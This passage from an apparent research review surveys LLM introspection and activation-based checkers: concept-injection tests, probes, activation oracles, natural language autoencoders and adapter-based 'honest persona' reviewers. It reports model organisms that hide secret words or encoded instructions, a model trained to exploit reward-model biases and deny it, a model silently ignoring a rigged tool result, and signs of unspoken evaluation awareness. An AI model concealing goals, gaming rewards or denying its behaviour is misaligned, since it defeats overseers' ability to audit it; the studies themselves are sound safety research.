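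The researchers tested this by swapping gate values between runs. When they set the 200 strongest gates in an injected run back to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed gate values into runs without an injection, the model reported one up to 25% of the time. Returning the gates to normal had much less effect on how often the model correctly named the concept when made to guess, which fell from 58% to 46%. Detecting an injection and naming the concept therefore seem to depend on mostly different parts of the model, as Lederman and Mahowald had inferred from its answers.

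The study also gives a good argument against explaining detection as a simple push towards "yes". If the model responded only to movement in one "yes" direction, adding the difference between two concepts might trigger detection, but subtracting it should not. For 23% of pairs made from easily detected concepts, adding and subtracting the difference both triggered detection.

Detection appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published versions from each training stage, false alarms disappeared after the stage that used these pairs, but not after training on good answers alone. No single topic in the data was essential, so the model had apparently not just learned set answers about injected thoughts.

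The same training probably teaches models to deny too much. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations responsible for refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector that is always added to the activations. On concepts that had not appeared in its training, it raised detection by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Learned over-denial could plausibly explain why the signal fades late in Qwen, though nobody has shown that the same parts are responsible there.

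Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, replaced the yes/no question with one about location. Their prompt contained ten marked words, and they injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to name the position or answer "none", and only its first word counted. A general push towards "yes" doesn't help the model choose the right position over the other nine. According to Zou and colleagues, such a push also can't explain the results of an earlier ten-sentence test in *Detecting the Disturbance*.

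The three small models named the right position between 44% and 66% of the time on average, while guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. With random vectors of the same size, they scored below that level, so a disturbance with no meaning apparently wasn't enough for them to locate it. But false alarms were common, as Llama-3.1-8B named a position in 37% of runs with no added vector, and the other two models did so in 11 to 12%. The researchers had also kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models would locate an arbitrary concept.

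The researchers traced the reports to two groups of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. *Gate heads* influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer influence which position it reports. To separate the two roles, the researchers copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The model named the position from the router heads' run in 38 to 40% of cases and the position from the gate heads' run in 3 to 5%. When the researchers restored the gate heads' normal outputs, the model mostly answered "none" even though the router heads still carried the location.

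The two studies differ on which parts of the model matter most. In Gemma3-27B, switching off attention layers made little difference, and the small networks that process each token separately mattered most. But the tasks differ. A model that has to report *where* an injection took place must move that information from the affected word to its answer, and only attention can do this. Both studies found that a separate mechanism suppresses the report. That fits the denials in *Latent Introspection*, and it means that a model's failure to report an injection may depend on its training as much as on what it could detect.

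### Labels that can be read off the input

Singh and colleagues accept many of these measurements but doubt that they show introspection, which they say requires two things. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone would not reveal. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from a representation *about* another state, such as "my answer was a guess". This second condition is close to Lindsey's fourth criterion.

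They first examined tests that seem to meet the first condition but don't. In one, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) adapted biofeedback, a technique in which people see live readings of their own bodily signals and learn to control them. The researchers recorded a model's activations as it read short sentences describing actions, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her". They divided the sentences into two groups according to where the activations lay along a chosen direction. They then gave the model labeled sentences and had it predict the labels of new ones. It did well, which the researchers took as a sign that it could monitor its own activations.

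However, the direction came from a probe for unethical behaviour, so a model could get most labels right by judging whether the action was wrong, without detecting anything about its activations. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained the probe on randomly shuffled labels, which still gave a real direction in the activations, but one with no particular meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

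This alone isn't conclusive, because a model might have access to meaningful directions in its activations but not to arbitrary ones. Ji-An and colleagues had also used the directions along which the activations varied most. In a second, stronger check, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words' initial representations, before any layer had processed them. The classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the models did.

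The same happened with a test of conflicting beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). Each prompt contradicted a known fact, for example by claiming that the capital of France was Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the model's activations carried each answer, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifier predicted the level for the true answer correctly 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma-3-27B. The classifier wasn't necessarily better at the task, because it had learned from 450 examples and Gemma from 30. But if the two names are enough to predict the level, a correct prediction isn't evidence that a model examined its own activations.

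The two results show that these tests could not have revealed whether the models had access to their states, not that the models lacked it. They also suggest a simple check for anyone planning such a test, which is to train a classifier on the input alone and see how well it performs.

### A strange prompt mistaken for an injection

Concept injection meets the first condition by design, because the prompt doesn't change. Singh and colleagues argue that it doesn't show whether the second condition is met. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same runs, so a model that can detect only that its state is unusual will still give the right answers.

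To separate them, they added a "gaslight" condition, which left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model to be obsessed with a concept, in about twenty lines such as "Think about sushi constantly." In one version of the test, the model could report either an injection or nothing. In another, it could also report that the prompt had manipulated it.

| Model and choices offered | Untouched runs called an injection | Real injections called an injection | Obsessive prompts called an injection |
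|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, two choices | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two choices | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three choices | 17% | 29% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, three choices, alternative wording | 12% | 40% | 17% |

Gemma was more than four times as likely to report an injection after a strange prompt as after a real injection. This is partly understandable with two choices, because a model that correctly noticed an odd state could only report it by answering "injection". But adding a third choice didn't solve the problem. With the main wording, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and mostly answered "injection", while Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

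Llama-3.1-70B did slightly better with the alternative wording than the researchers' summary suggests. It reported an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after an obsessive prompt, so it could distinguish the two to some extent. Its reports were still a poor guide to the cause, since it attributed 38% of the real injections to the prompt.

The results also call for caution because the researchers chose the layer at which each model detected injections best, and for Llama-3.1-70B in the main test this was layer 2 of 80. A change made so early is much like a change to the words themselves, and it may be harder to tell from a strange prompt than an injection two-thirds of the way through the model. The researchers also couldn't test the Claude models, because only Anthropic can inject concepts into them. The results still show that a model can pass the original test without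 being able to recognise an injection as such.

Passing the harder test would not show that a model meets the second condition. Suppose injections make the activations unusually large, and part of the model raises the probability of "my activations were altered" whenever they exceed some size. The reports could be perfectly accurate, but the model would be responding to size much as it responds to other features of its activations when it judges whether a film review is positive, which we wouldn't usually call introspection. Accuracy can't distinguish this model from one that represents its state *as* a state, because both give the same answers.

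Singh and colleagues suggest that better evidence would be a representation of "my processing is abnormal" that responds to many kinds of abnormality and that other parts of the model use, for example to hedge an answer. The representation should also not depend on simple cues such as the size of the activations. It should respond to an injection that leaves their size unchanged, and it should not respond when they are large for some ordinary reason.

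### Does noticing an anomaly count?

Defenders of the results mostly don't dispute that the models detect anomalies. Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection is not an alternative to introspection. By Lindsey's criteria, a model that detects a change inside itself is introspecting if the change caused its report, the influence didn't pass through text it had already written, and the report isn't a direct translation of the change into words. In Zou and colleagues' task, a vector for bread has to lead to an answer such as "6", which has nothing to do with bread, so the model has to do more with the disturbance than express it.

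Pearson-Vogel and colleagues make the more modest claim that models can report interventions. Their definition requires a causal link and information that outsiders lack, and they leave open the question of second-order monitoring. Little disagreement remains on this point, because Singh and colleagues say they are criticising a strong notion of introspection that the earlier researchers had not explicitly claimed.

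A different experiment by Lindsey provides the defenders' best evidence for something more than a reaction to strangeness. Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to say which word came to mind. Lindsey filled in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the vector for bread while the model was reading the sentence, the model tended to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for saying it.

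Injecting a different concept didn't have this effect, so a general disturbance wasn't enough. Injecting bread *after* the reply didn't either, so the word had to be present in the earlier activations. This suggests that the model compared its reply with what its earlier activations had been preparing, and so made practical use of information about its own state. This result comes closer to what Singh and colleagues ask for than the yes/no test does. The model could still be making a fairly simple comparison between a word and a matching pattern, and the same experiment shows how easily a false "intention" can mislead it.

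Lindsey also tested whether models confuse injected concepts with text. While a concept was injected, the models had to copy a sentence exactly in one run and name the word they were "thinking about" in another. All of them performed better than chance on both tasks. This shows that the models didn't simply read the injection as extra words in the text, but it doesn't show that they could have distinguished an injection from a prompt that dwells on the concept, because the experiment didn't test this.

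Training can greatly improve detection. Rivera and Africa (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to detect injections, and it detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues set such results aside because fine-tuning may install a mechanism specific to this task. Such a mechanism would still be good enough for an operator who wants to know whether someone has tampered with the activations.

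Most operators want to know whether a model is uncertain, biased or pursuing a goal of its own. These states arise from the model's ordinary processing, and nobody has shown that a model able to detect a vector added from outside can also detect them. Lindsey stresses that injection puts a model in a situation that never occurs in training or normal use. The results also depend on what the model is asked. When Opus 4.1 was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20% of untouched runs and 42% of injected ones, and only 2 of the 50 replies to injections suggested that it had recognised the concept.

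## Checkers that read the main model's activations

A model can deny that a concept was injected even when its activations contain clear evidence of it, as Qwen did in the previous section. A checker with access to those activations can read them directly instead of relying on the main model's report. The simplest tool for this is a probe, which gives a numerical answer to one fixed question. Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models to read activations and describe them in words. These models are more flexible than probes, but their mistakes are harder to notice.

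### What a probe's score means

To train a probe, researchers collect examples with known labels, such as true and false statements. They run the main model on each example and record its activations *h* at one layer. The most common kind of probe then computes

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp[−(*w*·*h* + *b*)])

where *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, *w*·*h* is the sum of their products, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The main model stays the same. In effect, the probe finds a direction in the activations along which the two groups separate, and it judges a new statement by its position along that direction.

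A probe's accuracy or AUROC means little unless it is measured on examples outside the training set. Activations at one layer consist of thousands of numbers, so the probe has thousands of weights and can perfectly separate a few dozen examples even if their labels are random. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) trained a probe to detect answers influenced by a user's opinion. Its AUROC was 0.77, but they measured this on the training examples and warn that it is probably too high.

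Testing a probe on new examples won't reveal that it relies on a shortcut if those examples contain the same shortcut. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a word secret, with four copies for each of five words. Their probes identified the secret word almost perfectly, even while the model was answering unrelated requests. But the probes' training and test examples came from the same copies. Fine-tuning changes a model's activations in many ways, so the probes may have recognised the copy rather than the word. A stricter test would train the probes on three of the four copies for each word and test them on the fourth.

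Even when a probe finds the right property, the model may not use it. A model that reads a French film review may register that the text is French without this affecting its verdict on the film. Similarly, a trace of the secret word in the activations while the model answers a question about something else doesn't mean that the word influenced the answer. To show that it did, researchers would have to edit the activations, as others did with Othello-GPT.

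### Asking questions about activations

A probe needs new labelled examples for every question. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, in which a language model takes activations as input and answers questions about them. OpenAI's o1 generated the training data, which paired conversations that followed an instruction with questions and answers about those conversations. For example, if the instruction told the assistant to talk like a pirate, a question might be about the assistant's tone. The instruction determined the right answer, but the model answering the question had to infer it from the activations.

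Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a wider range of questions. Their *activation oracle* is a copy of the main model with an adapter, and it works like this:

1. The researchers run the main model on a text and record its activations at one layer, for one or more tokens.
2. They give the oracle the layer number, a question, and a placeholder for each recorded activation. The question might be whether the text is positive.
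3. After the oracle's second layer, they add each recorded activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder, so that it becomes *h* + |*h*| *v*/|*v*|. The bars stand for the length of a vector.
4. The oracle writes its answer.

Scaling *v* to the length of *h* lets the oracle handle activations from different layers, but it also prevents the oracle from using information carried only by an activation's original length.

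The training set had about a million examples. Some were LatentQA's questions about hidden instructions, and others were yes/no questions made from seven labelled datasets. In the largest group, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations were recorded. These examples need no labelling because the text contains the answer. Training took 10 hours of processor time on one high-end chip for an 8-billion-parameter oracle and 90 hours for a 70-billion-parameter one.

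Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models whose secrets the researchers knew. The oracles had not been trained on activations from such models. In one test, 20 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. In another, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters followed encoded instructions that it had learned to conceal. The oracle worked out the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier method. On two of three such tasks, the oracle also did at least as well as the best text-only method, which had the model continue a phrase like "The secret is".

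The oracles did worse on facts about invented people. The researchers taught models the favourite food, sport and other details of 100 such people, then recorded the activations for a prompt that contained only a name. Oracles for the open models got about 14% of the details right, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The open models themselves correctly answered more than 80% of direct questions about these details, so asking them would have worked much better than using an oracle, which is more useful when the main model won't answer.

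### Whether a model reads itself best

If a model's own weights help it interpret its activations, an unrelated checker will be worse at interpreting them, even if it is more capable. Li, Guo and colleagues tested this with three kinds of explanation in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). For each kind, they obtained the right answers by running experiments or automated analyses on the main model, then trained several *explainers* to predict those answers.

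The first kind describes a *feature*, a direction in the activations that responds to a particular kind of text. The researchers took features of Llama-3.1-8B from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. As training labels, they used existing descriptions such as "city names", which an automated procedure had written by summarising the text that activated each feature. To score an explainer's description, they had another model use it to predict how active the feature would be at each word of a text, then correlated the predictions with the real values.

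The table gives these correlations, multiplied by 100. The explainers trained only on features, so the last two columns show how well they handled unfamiliar input.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole activations | Differences between two activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
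| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation trained first | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the most similar known feature in the same layer | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than a model almost nine times its size explained it. Much of the larger model's problem was that it needed a layer to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format, and this layer started out random. Training the layer beforehand let the larger model match the smaller one on new features and closed part of the gap on the other tests. Li similarly argues that an outside explainer has to learn this translation as well as the task. Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B, so closely related models can share the advantage.

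Llama-3.1-8B also learned faster. With 1,024 training features per layer, less than 1% of the total, it reached 71% of its final score on new features, while Qwen3-8B reached 35%. On whole activations, even the fully trained Qwen3-8B did much worse than looking up the label of the most similar known feature.

The second kind of explanation concerns cause and effect. The researchers had a model complete "Paris is the capital of", then repeated the run with some of its activations replaced by those from "Rome is the capital of". They recorded whether the answer changed and what it became. Qwen's predictions of its own results were exactly right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama's predictions of Qwen's results. When predicting Llama's results, Llama was exactly right 49% of the time and Qwen 42%.

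Explainers still reached most of this accuracy when the researchers trained them without the replacement activations. Qwen's accuracy on itself fell only to 60% and Llama's to 45%. Each model was still more accurate on itself without the activations than the other model was on it with them. A model can probably work out much of the answer by processing the sentence as it normally would, as in the self-prediction experiments.

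For the third kind, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and recorded how the model's answer changed when the hint was removed. Qwen predicted Llama's results exactly 33% of the time. Llama predicted its own exactly 18% of the time after training, down from 21% before. Li, Guo and colleagues still see a form of privileged access, because each model was better at explaining itself than at explaining the other. But someone choosing a checker for Llama needs to know which model explains Llama best, and in this test it was Qwen.

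### Small readers from another family

None of these explainers was smaller than the main model. A small, unrelated checker would have to convert the main model's activations into its own representations, and would lack the general ability that helped Qwen with the hints. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model to read activations from a Llama model of the same size. It correctly answered about 8% of questions on topics such as a country's currency, while a Llama reader correctly answered 64%.

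Small readers can do much better with more suitable training. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to rebuild a text of up to 64 tokens from a single activation. They gave the reader a module for translating activations and rewarded reconstructions that let another model answer questions about the text. With activations from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, a 4-billion-parameter reader scored 0.64 out of 1 on these questions. Mistral scored 0.59 when trained to read its own activations, and a 0.6-billion-parameter reader scored 0.52.

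A small model from another family can therefore extract a good deal from a larger model's activations. But these readers recovered the input text, which an operator usually already has. The result doesn't show that they could detect a hidden goal or tell whether the main model represents a statement as true. The reconstructions were also clumsy. In 30% of those from the 4-billion-parameter reader, at least half of the four-token phrases were repeats. However, the operator can compare the reconstruction with the real text before relying on an answer based on it.

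### Answers taken from the text

Because activations contain so much of the input text, a reader can answer many questions by recovering the text and reasoning from it. Its answers would then reveal no more than a text-only checker's. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested for this by asking models the same questions with the text and no activations. Llama answered 64% correctly, the same share as the Llama reader did with activations. Ministral answered 68% correctly with the text alone and 61% with activations.

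A stricter test uses the same words with a different internal state. Jakkli and colleagues gave a model maths problems, some of which lacked a necessary number. They collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in solutions to both kinds of problem. The oracle received activations only for these phrases and had to judge whether information was missing. For 53 of the 54 phrases, it gave the same verdict for the complete and incomplete problems, and it never identified what was missing.

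Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that tests like these can underestimate oracles, because they often answer "no" by default. On a test of whether a user's opinion had influenced an answer, an oracle's accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" separated influenced answers from uninfluenced ones with an AUROC of 0.83. This is a good reason to look at the scores as well as the answers. The argument is weaker for the test with missing numbers, where the oracle reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems, so it can't have been answering "no" by default.

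Other results show that readers don't rely only on the text. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a reader gave three different answers for the same text when the activations came from three models with different secret words. Jakkli and colleagues found that an oracle detected a weak push towards talking like a pirate before another model could find any change in the text.

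### Answers taken from the reader's own knowledge

The reader is a language model with knowledge of its own. Suppose the main model has learned that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and an operator asks the reader which city the main model takes to be the capital. The reader may answer Canberra because that is what it learned. The operator would then wrongly conclude that the main model knew the right answer and lied.

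Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested for this by teaching the main model details about invented people. When each person's country matched their name, as it usually would in real life, the reader named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details, its accuracy fell to 3%. With invented names and countries, it fell to zero.

In a reversed version of the test, the reader was taught the invented facts and the main model was not. The reader named people's favourite foods correctly 45% of the time. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since there were at most ten possible foods, but the activations can't have contained the facts. These readers had trained only on LatentQA's data, and the later oracles did somewhat better with invented people, but the test is worth running on any reader.

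An even simpler check is to run the reader without activations. Jakkli and colleagues did this with an oracle for Qwen, a Chinese model, asking it about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Its training had apparently reduced Qwen's tendency to censor these topics, so its answers were little evidence of what Qwen was withholding.

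### Invented answers and blind spots

Oracles sometimes give answers that have no apparent source. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept returning 10 and 12, even when the right answer was −8,369. Bauer and colleagues filtered out many invented answers by asking an oracle for a model's secret word ten times and accepting a word only if at least eight attempts agreed. Accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of cases produced an accepted answer. Checking for agreement also can't catch an error that the oracle makes every time, and it has the same weakness when operators use it to check a main model.

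In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a reader wrongly mentioned "book" in 40% of its descriptions of models that were hiding other words. A mention of "book" for a model that is hiding that word is therefore only weak evidence that the reader has detected the secret. Researchers need to know how often a reader gives the same answer about models for which it is false.

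A model trained to read activations can also learn to ignore the information it is supposed to find. In one set of tests by Bersia and Gaintseva, an oracle trained on the original model named a secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for those trained on models with the same secret. They had expected training on a model with the secret word to make an oracle better at finding it. Probes could still find the word in the oracle's own activations. One plausible explanation is that every training example contained the trace of the word, so the trace never helped the oracle choose between answers and the oracle learned to ignore it.

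*Activation oracles significantly underperform* (a forum post) reports that oracles trained from models that already had an odd habit rarely identified it. This is a problem for anyone who has no version of the main model without the habit. Some habits develop during pretraining, so such a version may not exist. To look for blind spots, a developer can plant known secrets in copies of the main model and see which ones the checker misses.

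### Descriptions without questions

A question can prompt a reader to make up a fitting answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by not asking one. They use two copies of the main model. One turns an activation *h* into a description, and the other turns the description back into an activation *ĥ*. Both train to make *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible. Their score is

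share of variation recovered = 1 − mean |*h* − *ĥ*|² / mean |*h* − *h̄*|²

where *h̄* is the average activation. It is 0 if the second copy does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. The copies in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model had to use a tool to calculate a sum. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method for tracing computations supported this.

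The researchers also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, and found them in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those evaluations, the model never wrote that it suspected anything. Nobody can check directly whether the suspicion was there, but the rate generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. They also found signs in 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. They recommend using the rates only for comparisons.

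The descriptions contain many mistakes about the input text, which anyone can find by comparing the two. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a replication on a small Qwen model, reports that the Opus 4.6 descriptions are 64% accurate for claims about a text's theme and 24% accurate for claims about its details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They therefore use the descriptions mainly to generate hypotheses, which they then test with other methods.

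The replication also shows that a description can be false and still allow a good reconstruction. Before the main training, both copies normally learn from Claude's summaries of the text. When the researchers replaced these with deliberately false ones, 99.3% of the finished system's claims were implausible, but it still recovered 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for the normal version. Most descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for the reconstruction. A version that trained only on the closing paragraph, which deals with that word, recovered 67%. The normal version was also wrong about most things, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

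All these methods need access to the main model's activations, and training a reader usually requires running the model on many thousands of texts. Anyone can do this with an open model. With a closed model, the developer has to do it or give someone else access, because a text-only service doesn't provide activations. Readers trained on an original model can often be reused on fine-tuned copies, but a new model generally needs a new reader. Bauer and colleagues note that reading the main model's written reasoning often gives the same insight as using an oracle. They expect oracles to be most useful for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down.

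## Reviewers built from the main model's own weights

A developer can switch on an adapter that makes the main model review the answer it has just written. The whole conversation stays in the model, whereas an activation reader receives a few recorded activations and has to work out what they mean. Florian Dietz and colleagues built a reviewer of this kind in *Split Personality Training*, published in February 2026. The reviewer has the main model's knowledge, its hidden instructions and the full text of the conversation, but whether it uses them depends on its training.

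### An honest persona in an adapter

A review takes four steps:

1. The main model answers the user with the adapter switched off.
2. The program replaces the marker that ends the answer with a special one and adds a sentence that introduces the review. In one version, the sentence is in the model's own voice and announces that it is now free to be honest about anything it did wrong. In another, it comes from the user.
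3. The program switches the adapter on. The model, now in what the researchers call its "honest persona", writes a review and ends it with a flag, either pass or fail.
4. The program deletes the review before the conversation continues.

Training the persona cannot change the main model's answers, because the adapter is off while the main model answers and the main model never sees the reviews. A developer can therefore make the persona as suspicious as they like without making the product worse. The introductory sentence names a topic, such as flattery, so an operator can have the persona look for a different problem without retraining it.

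Deciding what a correct review should contain is difficult because nobody knows what the main model represented when it answered. If the training reviews contained only what a careful reader could see in the answer, the persona might learn to imitate a careful reader, which a separate model could do just as well.

The researchers dealt with this by using pairs of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a task, such as giving feedback on a user's essay, and two sets of hidden instructions. One set was neutral, and the other encouraged misbehaviour, for example by telling the model to avoid upsetting the user. The main model answered under both. Claude then compared the answers, knowing which instructions had produced which, and wrote a review in the first person. The comparison let Claude tell whether praise came from the essay or from the instructions, which a reader who sees only one answer can't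 do. Finally, Claude removed unsuitable examples, including those where the misbehaviour was obvious from the text. This left 28,321 examples from six models, covering eleven topics.

The pairs show what caused the misbehaviour, but not whether the main model represented it as misbehaviour. The researchers wanted only examples in which the model was aware of the problem, but Claude had to judge this from the text too.

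### A model that exploits invented biases

For the main test, the researchers used a public version of a model that Anthropic had designed as a challenge for auditors. Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, which scores its answers. The test model, a version of Llama-3.3-70B, had learned about a fictional Oxford study that found that reward models have odd preferences, such as favoring answers that mention a country's population or encourage people to vote. It had also learned to cater to these preferences and to deny doing so.

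Half of the answers in the test showed one of these habits. The table calls them "affected".

| Reviewer | Whose answers it trained on | Activations for the answer | Affected answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model without the adapter | None | Original | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Untouched Llama-3.3-70B | None | Its own | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Persona | Untouched Llama's | Recomputed | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
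| Persona | Main model's | Recomputed | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Persona | Untouched Llama's | Original | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
| Persona | Main model's | Original | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

The 0% in the top row results from how Anthropic trained the model, so the rise to 96.6% shows that the adapter can undo a trained denial. When the researchers trained the persona on the main model's own answers, they left out all four topics related to exploiting rewards. The persona still flagged 96.3% of the affected answers, which suggests that it can detect kinds of misbehaviour it was not trained on.

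The untouched Llama is the more useful comparison. It caught almost half of the exploits just by reading the answers, though the researchers describe the exploits as invisible to outside readers. This is unsurprising, since an answer that suddenly urges the user to vote looks odd to anyone. The untouched model had no training in writing reviews, so the 50-point gap combines the effect of that training with whatever the persona gained from the main model's weights. To separate the two, the researchers would have to give the untouched model the same training and have it review the same answers.

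The text of the reviews is better evidence that the weights matter, because it contains information an outside model could not have had. One review included the line "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically", and the fictional Oxford study appeared in many. None of the persona's training examples contained these biases. With no conversation to review, the persona could still list some of the model's habits, such as asking German users for tips, which an outside model also could not have done.

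A reader who had memorised the list of biases could flag any text that fits it, whoever wrote it, without knowing why the model wrote a particular answer. According to the longer report on *Split Personality Training*, the clean answers came from the original Llama, so the persona was already judging text that the main model had not written. A harder test would include answers by other writers who mention a population because it is relevant. If the persona confessed to exploiting a bias in those answers, it would be matching text against the list.

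### Original and recomputed activations

The best persona used an adapter that was on from the beginning of the text, so the model processed the whole conversation again with altered weights instead of reusing the activations that the main model had computed while answering. In the other version, the adapter affects only the tokens after the answer, and the persona works from the original activations. This takes less computation, because the program doesn't have to process the conversation twice, and it is closer to the idea of a model examining its own state. But it was less accurate, and depending on the training data, the persona missed 22% of the affected answers or wrongly flagged 22% of the clean ones.

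The original activations may still contain the necessary information, but the 96% figure can't show how much they revealed. It measures how well a modified copy of the main model judges the text. With the adapter on from the start, that copy can reread the answer with the review in mind and extract details that the main model didn't need.

The reported accuracy is probably also somewhat too high. The researchers trained each version only once, tried two to four introductory sentences for each, and reported the best result. For the personas trained on the main model's own answers, the choice of sentence changed accuracy by up to 9 percentage points.

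In a smaller experiment, the researchers tried to estimate how much the persona relies on self-knowledge. They swapped the hidden instructions within pairs of examples, so that each answer appeared under instructions that had not produced it. The swap lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for a persona of Google's Gemma-3-12B that trained on and reviewed Gemma's own answers, and by 4.5 points for one that trained on and reviewed Qwen's. Gemma can't recall reasons for answers it didn't write, so the researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge.

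The researchers conclude that self-knowledge and surface clues matter about equally, but acknowledge that the estimate is rough. The two sets of answers may differ in other ways, and the comparison covers only the accuracy that the swap removed. It does not show where the remaining accuracy came from.

### Probes, made-up statistics and flags

On Qwen3-14B, the researchers compared the persona with a probe trained on the same data, using Claude's verdicts as the correct answers. On topics that both had trained on, the persona agreed with Claude 93.9% of the time and the probe 88.2%. The gap was wider on new topics, where the persona scored 90.6% and the probe 81.0%. A probe takes much less compute to run, but this one received only an average of the activations across the answer, while the persona could read every word.

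The persona was very bad at spotting made-up statistics unless its training had included them. The researchers suggest that a model may represent the fact that it is flattering a user, but may not represent an invented number as false. If so, the persona lacks the information it would need. This is a serious gap, because false but plausible figures are among the errors ordinary users are most likely to meet.

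The flag can also contradict the review. Some reviews correctly described an exploit, argued that it was legitimate in this case, and passed the answer. When the researchers asked the persona about its coding habits, it denied using camelCase names in Python or wrapping web pages in unnecessary containers. Both were among the habits the model had been taught to believe reward models score highly. The flag was a pass, but anyone who read the denial would have good reason to check the model's code. Someone who targets the persona directly can also manipulate it into passing a harmful answer.

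### When one answer in a hundred is affected

Half the answers in the test were affected, but misbehaviour may be rarer in normal use. Suppose it affects 1 answer in 100, and the best persona reviews 10,000 answers with the same error rates as in the test.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 affected answers | 97 | 3 |
| 9,900 clean answers | 465 | 9,435 |

share of flags that are right = 96.6 / (96.6 + 465.3) = 17%

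About five in six of the persona's flags would be false alarms. By the same calculation, 22% of the untouched Llama's flags would be right, slightly more than the persona's, because it rarely flags a clean answer. But it would miss 54 of the 100 affected answers, while the persona would miss 3. Only 4% of flags would be right for the persona that trained on the main model's answers and kept the original activations.

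But a pass would be very reassuring, because only about 1 in 2,800 passed answers would be affected. The persona could therefore narrow 10,000 answers down to about 560 for a closer check.

The number of flags would be a poor test of whether a model has a bad habit at all, because the persona would flag 5.6% of this model's answers and 4.7% of a perfectly clean model's. An auditor would do better to read the reviews and check whether many describe the same exploit, provided that the persona's false flags don't also keep describing the same one.

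### Adapters that describe a model's habits

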